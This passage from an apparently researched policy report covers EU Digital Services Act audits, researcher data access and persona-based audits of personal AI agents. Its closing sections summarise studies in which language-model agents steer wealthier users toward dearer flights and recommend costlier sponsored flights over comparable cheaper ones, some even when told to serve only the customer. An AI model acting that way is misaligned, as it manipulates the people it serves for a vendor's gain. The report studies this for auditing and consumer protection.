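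Articles 34 and 35 require very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. The assessment must consider how recommender systems, advertising and the use of data contribute to these risks. An agent could plausibly count as such a risk if it systematically misread the preferences of the people it acts for in ways that favoured its vendor. The auditors would then have to judge whether the company had identified the risk properly and whether its countermeasures worked.

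*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 audits and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Act also requires companies to assess risky new features before launch. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do so, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

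### The record so far

The large accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's figures show how the results changed in the second year.

| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
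| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Negative conclusions on recommender duties | 13–25%, depending on the duty | None |

The percentages for individual duties add up to 100% but exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so they probably make the record look more complete than it is. For instance, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in 2025 because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

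It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better compliance. Companies did fix some problems, but audit firms apply different standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how audits of eight platforms assessed the duty to label influencers' commercial posts. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others, yet they found all eight platforms compliant. The disappearance of negative conclusions on recommender systems is therefore weak evidence that the systems improved.

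Companies had not yet published all of that year's reports by 1 December 2026, so no comparable totals exist. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a disagreement between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI Consulting, in the reports already available. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adult users. FTI Consulting rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

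The Commission had already criticised Pornhub on the same subject in March 2026. *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying* (Bellissens, 2026) reports its preliminary findings that the four pornography sites had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough and had given more weight to commercial concerns. These findings are not final, but they make it harder to dismiss FTI's view as one firm's unusual reading of the law.

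FTI considered the company's argument on its merits, as an auditor of a personal agent would need to do. But auditors can only recommend changes, and Pornhub did not adopt age checks even after two negative ratings.

### Choosing a more cautious auditor

Albert reports that FTI, whose audit of X was published in 2024, was the only firm in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, advertising and use of data. X said that it had a separate assessment of its data risks but did not give it to the auditors.

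X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission, which was investigating the same matters, might reach a different view. For the next audit it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties under investigation.

Albert sees this as a sign that companies can replace a critical auditor with a more deferential one. The change does not prove that X wanted a gentler opinion, because the DSA allows companies to switch auditors and some other EU audit rules require it. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Most of the others had little reason to switch because they had received no negative conclusion on the risk duties. Pornhub, however, kept FTI as its auditor after a negative rating on minors.

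Auditors defend their silence on matters under investigation. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows auditors to withhold an opinion for this reason. KPMG also defends cautious audits by arguing that the risk duties are broad and subjective and need more official guidance.

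The industry's argument would justify warning that new evidence could change the auditor's conclusion. It is a less convincing reason to give no conclusion, since auditors always work with incomplete evidence and the rules require only reasonable assurance. FTI reached conclusions about both X and Pornhub during Commission investigations.

The European Commission responds to concerns about independence partly through its audit rules, which forbid companies from influencing auditors' methods or conclusions and require the audit report to include the contract between company and auditor. The rules also describe audits as one of several sources of information for regulators, which limits the damage a poor audit can do but does not make the audit more reliable. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors could withhold opinions during an investigation.

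### Does ChatGPT's designation cover an agent?

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists the companies' own figures for monthly EU users: 159.1 million for ChatGPT, 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's figure covers only people who use its search function, who are only part of its EU audience.

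The European Commission's press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts, including by searching the web. The release does not specify which parts of the product count as the search engine. This matters for Ana, whose agent might search for flights, consult a stored memory, and then book through a partner's app.

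The narrow reading is that the designation covers only search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the conversational part. OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* also names "ChatGPT search" as the service under the DSA. The Commission has designated services for only some of their functions before. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, and WhatsApp on the basis of its Channels feature, according to PPC Land.

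Vermeulen and Lemoine also set out a broader reading. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one of these systems. The Commission uses similar words in its press release, where it claims the power to investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, any related system.

The broader reading is more persuasive where another function affects the search. If the memory "prefers business class" determines which flights ChatGPT looks for, an assessment of the search that ignored the memory would miss the cause of any resulting error. A booking through a partner's app with no web search is harder to fit within the designation. The 2025 audit report published by X (2025) makes the company responsible for determining which duties apply to it, and an audit of ChatGPT could likewise leave the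 first decision to OpenAI.

Classification as a search engine also removes some duties. Article 27, which requires disclosure of ranking parameters, applies to "providers of online platforms", and the DSA treats search engines as a separate category. KPMG likewise describes Article 27 as a duty of VLOPs and Article 38 as a duty of both VLOPs and VLOSEs. PPC Land nevertheless writes that ChatGPT will have to disclose its ranking parameters. Someone could read Article 38's opening reference to "the requirements set out in Article 27" as extending them to search engines, but that is weak support for a duty that Article 27 itself gives only to platforms.

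The ban on manipulative design in Article 25 has the same limit. Two of the duties most relevant to a biased agent therefore don't apply to ChatGPT, unless the Commission also designates part of it as a platform. OpenAI still has to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, offer an option without profiling for any recommender system it uses, and keep a public record of its advertisements.

### When the first audit is due

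Reports differ on when these obligations begin. *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (MLex, 2026) and *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) both give a deadline of the end of November 2026, although the second also says that ChatGPT has four months to comply. PPC Land gives the end of December.

The European Commission's press release gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so the November date is a month too early. The exact day depends on when OpenAI received the notification. OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when the obligations begin.

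Under the Commission's audit rules, the first audited period also starts four months after notification, and the auditors must finish their report within a year of that date. If OpenAI received the notification on the day of the announcement, the first audit of ChatGPT is due by the end of December 2027. OpenAI would then have up to three months to publish the report, so the public may not see it until the end of March 2028.

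### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can investigate without waiting for an audit. It supervises ChatGPT together with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator (the national authority that supervises compliance with the DSA). Article 67 lets the Commission demand information from a company, and Article 68 lets it interview anyone who agrees to talk. Under Article 69, it can inspect the company's premises and require explanations of its algorithms, data handling and business practices. Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms and appoint its own outside experts to help.

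Auditors can see much of the same material as the Commission, but if a company holds something back, they can only report the problem or decline to reach a conclusion. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for incorrect or misleading information, and up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. It also chooses its own experts and questions. For example, it could order OpenAI to explain whether advertising income affects which flights an agent considers, as long as it connected the question to a duty in the DSA, such as the duty to assess risks to consumer protection.

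The Commission has used these powers to ask about recommender systems, the second most common subject of its information requests after systemic risks. By January 2026, according to KPMG, it had sent 58 requests, 15 of which had led to investigations. Only one had ended in a fine, of €120 million against X.

Enforcement has since increased. PPC Land lists fines of €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July, and a new investigation into X's recommender systems. Also in July, the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Instagram and Facebook. That case is closest to the fault at issue here, because an addictive feed can keep people watching when they would rather stop.

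The DSA sets no deadline for ending an investigation, and Temu was fined two years after its designation. On the same timetable, a decision against ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028. The Commission also chooses which suspicions to pursue. Outsiders who want to use company data to investigate other suspicions must apply for it as vetted researchers under Article 40.

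## Getting company data as a vetted researcher

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from a designated service. They can ask the company for data that is already public on its website or app (paragraph 12), or ask a Digital Services Coordinator to make the company share non-public data (paragraph 4). Researchers studying a preference model mostly need the non-public data, such as the interests a service has inferred for a user and the options it ranked lower.

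### Public data comes first

Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires applicants to consider first whether public data would meet their needs (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). Researchers request public data directly from the company, and a coordinator cannot do it for them. To get it, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and need it to study a systemic risk. They don't have to belong to a research organisation, so a campaign group can apply.

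A travel platform's list prices and reviews are public. A researcher could use the prices to check whether a cheaper flight was on sale when Ana booked hers, but not whether the platform showed it to her.

Companies disagree about what counts as public, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) describes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Bruns also reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. YouTube lets researchers in Google's programme collect public pages automatically, which Democracy Reporting International (2025) cites as evidence that less restrictive access is workable.

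The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for not giving researchers access to its public data. It had reached this finding provisionally in July 2024, and in October 2025 it reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok and Meta, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The fine did not concern non-public data. No company could have broken the duty to share that data by then, because no coordinator had yet sent a request under paragraph 4.

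### What an applicant must prove

Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a designated travel platform shows more expensive flights to people it classifies as big spenders. The platform's EU base is in Ireland, so the team can apply directly to the Irish coordinator or through the Dutch one, which makes an initial assessment. The Irish coordinator decides either way, as it does for most designated services.

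Article 40(8) sets seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don’t succeed* describes how an application from the Netherlands failed five of them.

| Condition | What the applicant has to provide | Result of the Dutch application |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Proof, such as an employment contract | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration for the specific project | Failed |
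| Disclosure of funding | The funder, the amount and the duration | Not among the listed failures |
| Security and confidentiality | Technical, legal and organisational safeguards | Failed |
| Necessary and proportionate data | Reasons for the data and the period requested | Failed |
| A permitted purpose | A link to a systemic risk or to measures against one | Not among the listed failures |
| Free publication of results | A commitment that also respects data protection | Failed |

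The three applicants wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of it was public but hard to obtain through TikTok's research interface, and some was internal, such as reported posts and moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received Ireland's refusal on 19 February 2026.

Goanta and Iamnitchi failed to prove their affiliation even though they worked full-time at two universities. Ireland assesses only documents in English or Irish, and some of theirs were in other languages. Their security plans followed standards that had satisfied research funders, but the coordinator wanted more. They conclude that an application is a legal procedure and that universities should involve their lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start.

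The team also applied before much of the official guidance existed. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported Ireland's guidance for applicants the day after the refusal. This one case shows how much proof the coordinator expects, but not how it would treat a well-documented application.

According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, researchers with a commercial interest are ineligible even if they disclose it. This would exclude an auditor working for a competitor of the platform. A civil society organisation may qualify if it does scientific research as part of a public-interest mission. Researchers can apply from outside the EU. Each platform requires a separate application, so comparing three travel sites would take three applications.

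### From application to data

Article 40 and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) together set out the procedure. The regulation is a delegated act, meaning detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law. The coordinator has 80 working days from the application to refuse it or send the company a "reasoned request", and can extend this period if it explains why. It may consult independent experts and data protection authorities before it decides.

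The reasoned request specifies which data the company must provide, by what date, for how long and under what conditions. The coordinator publishes a summary on the portal, so other researchers can see what it approved.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can argue that it does not have access to the data, for instance because the data does not exist or is encrypted. Or it can argue that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

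The coordinator has 15 days to rule on the company's request. On the second ground, it considers how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. If the company disagrees with the ruling, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the coordinator can decline. If the coordinator accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. The company pays for the mediation, and if the two sides don't agree, the coordinator's ruling stands.

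A dispute that used all the time these deadlines allow would take 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months from the application. This excludes extensions, the company's time to deliver the data, and litigation. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, written by the Irish law firm Matheson for its clients, notes that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, which sets tight time limits.

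Researchers may receive the data through an interface or have to work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that they can log into but not copy data from. The company or a third party can run this system. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, provide enough computing power for the project and keep logs of access. A team investigating a company might prefer a third party, because a company that ran the system itself could learn from the logs what the team suspected.

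The company cannot ban standard analysis software or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions. But researchers can use the data only for the approved project and cannot show it to a journal's peer reviewers. Another team would have to apply separately to check the result.

### Which data would reveal a preference model

The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can request. Several would help the Dutch team find out how the travel platform treats people like Ana.

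| Data named in the delegated act | What it could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual histories of exposure and engagement | Which flights Ana saw and which she opened | Flights the system rejected before showing her the list |
| Data used to personalise recommendations | Whether her business-class receipts affected the results | Who paid for those tickets |
| Data on profiling and ad targeting, including the cost per click | Whether advertisers pay more to reach supposed big spenders | Commission on bookings |
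| Results of A/B tests | Whether a new default changed spending or cancellations | Effects the company did not measure |
| Prices, quantities and characteristics of goods and services | Whether the platform offered a cheaper, similar flight | Flights sold only elsewhere |

Researchers can ask for data outside these examples, including commission rates and the flights the system rejected, if they can justify the request.

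Companies must give vetted researchers the codebooks, records of changes and descriptions of system architecture they need to understand the data they receive. If a log contained a field called "spend tier", the platform would have to explain it. The delegated act's examples do not include documents explaining how a ranking works. Under Article 40(3), the coordinator and the Commission have the right to a full explanation of an algorithm's design, logic and testing, but vetted researchers do not.

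With commission rates, the team could examine something that outsiders can rarely vary themselves. Suppose an airline raises its commission in March, and the platform then puts it first in 29% of searches instead of 20%. For airlines whose commission did not change, the share rises from 20% to 22%. The estimated effect of the commission is:

(29 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 7 percentage points

The team would have to rule out other explanations, such as a fare cut in the same month. To learn whether the change left travellers worse off, it could link the logs to a survey of consenting travellers, since the delegated act anticipates that researchers will combine company data with other sources. The team could then estimate both the value to the principal and the vendor's income for the same choices. But the platform would have to identify those travellers in its records, which would make the data protection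 case harder to make.

Researchers have to describe the data they request without having seen it. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* reports that researchers have called this the "data standoff". Companies must publish catalogues of their data to help, but Weller described the existing ones as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers can also request data that the catalogues don't list.

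Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that companies use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. That restriction would defeat the Dutch team's purpose. A table of average fares by country cannot show whether the platform gave different flights to two travellers with the same needs because it had labelled one of them a big spender.

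### Is a biased agent a systemic risk?

Paragraph 4 covers only research that helps to detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, or to assess the measures companies take against them. Under Article 34(1)(b), these risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, among them a "high level of consumer protection". It is debatable whether misreading users' preferences in a vendor's favour falls under this heading.

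The wording supports including it. The risk must stem from a service's design, functioning or use, and Article 34 specifically mentions algorithmic systems. An agent that steers its principals towards more expensive products because of how the vendor built it fits that description. The Commission's examples of useful data also include advertising prices and the prices of goods sold on a platform, which suggests that it was not thinking only of elections and illegal content.

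Small individual losses can also add up to a large total. If a service with 50 million users made 2% of them overpay by €10 a year, those users would lose €10 million a year in total. Since the research may aim to detect a risk, applicants should not have to prove a fault exists before receiving the data they need to look for it.

The main objection is that almost any overcharging affects consumer protection. If every case counted, the word "systemic" would exclude nothing, and coordinators would have to handle ordinary consumer complaints. The phrase "consumer protection" comes from Article 38 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires EU policies to ensure a high level of it. That is more clearly an instruction to lawmakers than a right Ana could use to get a cheap flight.

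Legal scholars also tend to describe the purpose of data access in grander terms. Liesenfeld, in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, writes that lawmakers hoped to get evidence about possible threats to society and democracy. A coordinator who took this view might consider €10 a year too trivial, especially since Article 34 requires companies to consider how severe and probable a risk is.

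But in practice, systemic risk already covers more than the law explicitly lists. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes a strong consensus that disinformation is a key systemic risk, although Articles 34 and 35 do not explicitly mention it. If disinformation counts, it would be hard to exclude consumer protection, which the law does mention.

On the better reading, a consumer harm counts when it affects many people and results from how the service works. A system that misreads users' preferences in vendors' favour can meet both tests, because the misreading is a pattern across many choices. An application should therefore describe the group affected, the suspected part of the system and the likely scale of the losses. "Does inferred spending power raise the fares that EU travellers pay?" would be a much stronger research question than "Does the platform recommend bad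 flights?"

Researchers may be able to get data more easily if the company has already recognised the risk. Suppose OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT lists commercial influence on answers, with the separation of ads from answers as the countermeasure. A researcher could then request data to test whether the separation works, since assessing such measures is a permitted purpose in its own right. If OpenAI left the risk out, she would have to make the full case for it herself.

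No coordinator has yet approved a request on this basis. The refusal of the Dutch application doesn't help settle the question, because that project concerned elections and its purpose was not among the reasons given for refusal. A researcher studying an agent must also show that the designation covers the function she wants to examine, which is uncertain for ChatGPT's memory and booking functions.

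### What companies object to

While the Commission was drafting the delegated act, companies argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell this data. Her reply is convincing for public posts, which X sells through a paid interface, but less convincing for a person's complete viewing or conversation history, which can reveal their health, politics and finances.

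The privacy concern also has a precedent in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data that an academic's app had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users.

The delegated act protects privacy mainly by restricting how researchers use the data. Researchers must identify a legal basis under the GDPR, justify each request for personal data and describe their safeguards. The coordinator can also require them to use a secure environment. Companies can't argue that the GDPR gives them no legal basis for sharing the data, because Article 40(4) legally obliges them to share it.

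The European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR on 17 September 2026. The guidelines have chapters on recommender systems and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access under Article 40. Under the guidelines, coordinators and data protection authorities should consult each other when their responsibilities overlap. This should reduce the chance that one authority approves a request and another objects to it, but the guidelines don't give researchers a standard set of safeguards to copy.

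The security objection is strongest for documents about ranking, because a dishonest seller could use them to push its products up the list. If sharing a document would create a significant vulnerability, the company must tell the coordinator and, where possible, offer alternative information. The Dutch team may not need the exact formula, because a record of which flights moved up after a commission change would be more useful to it and harder for a seller to exploit.

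Trade secrets are likely to cause more trouble in an audit for vendor bias, because the commission a partner pays is both commercially sensitive and central to the investigation. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions of access, but they are not automatic grounds for refusal.

A compromise could still weaken the study. For example, the platform could replace airlines' names with codes and rank their commissions without giving the amounts. The team could then count how often errors favoured the better-paying airline, but not calculate how much the platform gained. It would miss a bias that appeared in few bookings but earned a great deal from each one. If the platform coded the names but supplied the amounts in a secure environment, it would protect most of the secret and the team could still calculate the gain.

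### The record so far

The procedure for researchers did not begin until the delegated act entered into force on 29 October 2025. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had tried to use Article 40(4) on 17 February 2024, when it expected the rules to apply.

That week AlgorithmWatch sent the German coordinator a new request, which it describes in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the summary. It argues that the feature threatens media pluralism by taking readers away from publishers.

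Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applications sought data from social media platforms, and the research topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter reported the next day in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet received data, though a Commission official said national regulators were getting closer to granting access.

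Weller said on 16 September that coordinators had not approved any application. The 80 working days for an application filed as late as 19 May would have ended in about the second week of September, so nearly all of the 49 applicants should have had a refusal or a notice of delay by then. Weller said coordinators were reviewing applications very closely, over several rounds of questions. This may help requests survive a legal challenge, but researchers had not received any data through the process nearly a year after the portal opened.

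If Weller was right, AlgorithmWatch had received neither approval nor data by mid-September. Any later approval should appear on the portal. Some national authorities were still introducing researchers to the procedure at the end of the year. Slovenia's regulator, for example, scheduled an event on it for 2 December, according to Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*.

According to Gardener, the United Kingdom has no equivalent right in force, and a British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers there still face significant barriers. The United States has no equivalent federal right either. Companies can also end voluntary access. Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024, as *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes.

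In the EU, ChatGPT's duties as a designated search engine begin around the turn of the year. If a team applied for OpenAI's data on 4 January 2027, the 80 working days would end in late April, and a dispute that took the full time allowed at each stage would last until late August. OpenAI could change the model behind ChatGPT several times in those months, so the team should ask for records of which version made each choice.

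## Testing personal AI agents with invented users

The team can test agents with invented users while its application for company data is pending. A sock puppet on a video site has to watch videos for days before the service has much of a preference model to examine. A personal agent reads whatever its user gives it access to, so the team can write the invented user's whole history in advance, including a salary, an employer and an inbox, and can also tell the agent what the user wants.

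### From sock puppets to personas

The auditor writes two versions of a persona that differ in one detail, such as whether Ana's mailbox contains the business-class receipts. Both versions send the agent the same request, and the agent chooses from the same flights at the same prices. As in a sock-puppet audit, the auditor compares the two versions' averages over many runs.

The test gives the agent a fixed list of flights, so it shows what the agent infers and chooses but not which flights the agent would have found by itself.

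An auditor who suspects many influences can vary them together. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a travel assistant picks one of five invented hotels. The researchers independently randomise each hotel's rating, price, chain membership, list position and several other features, so they can estimate each one's effect over many runs. An auditor could add the hotel's commission as another feature. Changing one detail at a time takes more runs, but the results are easier to explain to a company or a regulator.

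### The same traveller, rich and poor

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents treat rich and poor users differently. It used 32 personas, all called Alex, made by combining five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Sixteen personas are wealthy, and each has a poor twin who matches on the other four attributes.

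The agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. One catalogue held flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883. The others held health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science.

In the flight tests, each persona asked for a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, or a flight under $200. The researchers combined these four requests with five neutral remarks, such as "I need to make a decision soon", to make 20 prompts. They tested every combination of 32 personas, 20 prompts, 13 ways of giving the agent personal information, three catalogues and 13 models, for a total of 324,480 runs. In a smaller set of runs, the agent had no information about the user.

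They then calculated:

gap = E[p | wealthy] − E[p | poor]

Here p is the average price of the five recommendations, and E is the average over the personas in each group. When agents could look up all five attributes, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy personas in every catalogue that produced reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall. Averaged over the four requests, its gap was $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

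Personal information raised the price of what agents recommended to wealthy personas more than it lowered the price for poor ones. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended wealthy personas flights that cost $85 more and poor personas flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, the recommendations cost $172 more for wealthy personas and $14 less for poor ones, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

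### When a dearer flight is a mistake

The request "Find me a flight" leaves the price open. A wealthy traveller may prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a human assistant who knew her finances might well book one. A gap after this request shows that the agent uses wealth as evidence of taste. It doesn't show that the agent misread Alex, because the researchers never decided what kind of seat Alex likes, so regret can't be calculated. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show whether users are better or worse off. The $198 figure includes this request, so it doesn't measure harm either.

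Alex's wish is clear when she asks an agent to "find the cheapest" flight. Given this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy personas and $128 to poor ones. The $208 difference is the gap between the two groups, though the paper's discussion describes it as the excess over the cheapest option. The wealthy personas' average excess was at least $208, because the five cheapest flights in the catalogue cannot average more than the $128 in the poor personas' lists. A careful reader could still pick a cheap flight if the list included one, but Alex would not have that chance if the agent bought the ticket itself.

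Both versions of Alex used the same words, and poor travellers dislike long layovers too. Even if people who ask for the cheapest flight usually mean the cheapest reasonable one, that doesn't justify treating the two differently. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can afford. An explicit limit of $200 nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Auditors should test both wordings, because an agent may follow a price limit but still reinterpret "cheapest".

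The choice of request also changes which model looks worst. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest average gap on flights, but when the user asked for the cheapest flight, its gap was only $20 and GPT-5's was $21. An auditor looking for misreadings should be more worried about Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Hiding the user's finances

The researchers also tested whether users could protect themselves by hiding information. In some runs the agent looked up Alex's attributes with a tool, and in others it read an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same whether Alex was rich or poor. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" reported $847,000 in capital gains for the rich Alex and $31,400 in wages for the poor one.

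| What the agent could read | Flight gap, Claude Opus 4.8 | Flight gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flight gap, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | $198 | $177 | $92 |
| All except finances | $4 | $17 | −$1 |
| All except employment | $224 | $197 | $123 |
| All ten emails | $59 | $91 | $41 |
| Any two emails | $248 | $175 | $149 |
| Subject lines only | −$2 | −$1 | $0 |

Hiding users' financial information almost removed the gap, but hiding their employment information widened it. The same happened with insurance, where GPT-5.5's gap rose from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models gave more weight to the financial information that remained. A user who blocked access to her employment details as a precaution could therefore get more expensive recommendations.

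Reading two emails often had a larger effect than reading ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of the two-email runs, so it had little other information to use. A real mailbox holds thousands of messages, and the test cannot show whether the financial ones would get lost among the rest or whether the agent would search for them.

An auditor has to compare an agent's choices as well as check the log of what it read. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-9B looked up the user's finances at similar rates, in 87% and 95% of runs, but their flight gaps were $13 and $138.

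### Who gains

Even the $208 is not evidence that the agents misread Alex in the vendor's favour. The researchers gave them a neutral instruction and attached no commission to any option, so the vendor gained nothing from Alex's flights in any run.

To reveal a bias, the auditor would again have to switch which airline pays the commission. Just adding a commission on fares would not be enough, because a careless agent that books more expensive flights also earns its vendor more.

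She also has to know what the model favours when no sponsor has paid. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models more than 2,000 questions that different types of consumer might ask, such as budget-conscious or health-conscious ones. Gemini and GPT favoured American brands and places whichever type of consumer was asking. If an American hotel chain later became a sponsor, an auditor who tested only after the deal could wrongly attribute this existing preference to the sponsorship.

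*TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) included a vendor that stood to earn a commission. A simulated traveller considered the same package twice, once with a message from a language model that was told it was selling for commission and once with a plain factual description. A second model rated how each message made the package seem, for example how well it suited the traveller and how risky it was. A fixed rule then turned those ratings into a decision to accept or refuse.

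With one model as the reader, the commission-aware message produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 pairs, a net 11 of 143. With another model, it produced 3.5 more per 100, which could have been chance, though a larger run found a significant increase of 3.0. These figures apply only to close decisions, because Liu chose cases in which a little persuasion could change the outcome. The factual description contained no sales language, so the test cannot separate the effect of commission from that of ordinary salesmanship.

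### Telling the agent who the sponsors are

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the original version of the two-flight experiment that Maier and colleagues repeated. The system prompt, which is the operator's hidden instruction to the model, suggested favouring the sponsors but did not require it. The sponsored flight was more expensive and otherwise comparable, so choosing it was a mistake whatever the user's tastes. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's tendency to favour a particular airline could not explain the results.

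Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

Across all models, users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for poorer users. This is stronger evidence of a misreading than the result of the neutral request to find Alex a flight, because the sponsored option cost more and was no better.

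Wu and colleagues then gave the models exact figures for the user's wealth and the airline's commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. β measures how much weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ how much it gives to the company's income. With fares of $600 and $1,350, the term after β is −0.15 for a user with $5,000 and about −0.004 for a user with $200,000. The equation therefore treats the same waste of $750 as nearly harmless to a rich user. Most models responded to the user's side of the equation, but their response to the commission was much less consistent.

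Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a user with $5,000, it recommended the sponsored flight in 71%, 70% and 71% of trials at commissions of 1%, 10% and 20%. At a commission of 10%, it recommended that flight in 10% of trials for a user with $500 and in 88% for a user with $200,000.

An auditor looking for bias could raise one sponsor's commission, see no change in the agent's choices, and wrongly clear an agent that favours every sponsor it knows about. A better test would add and remove the sponsorship itself, or move it to the cheaper airline.

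Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. A vendor therefore cannot prove that its agent acts in the customer's interest by showing that it was told to.

### What a short request from the user can do

In their reproduction, published in May 2026, Maier and colleagues retested only two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and added ten with freely downloadable weights. They tested the request for a neutral table and three other short additions to the user's question.

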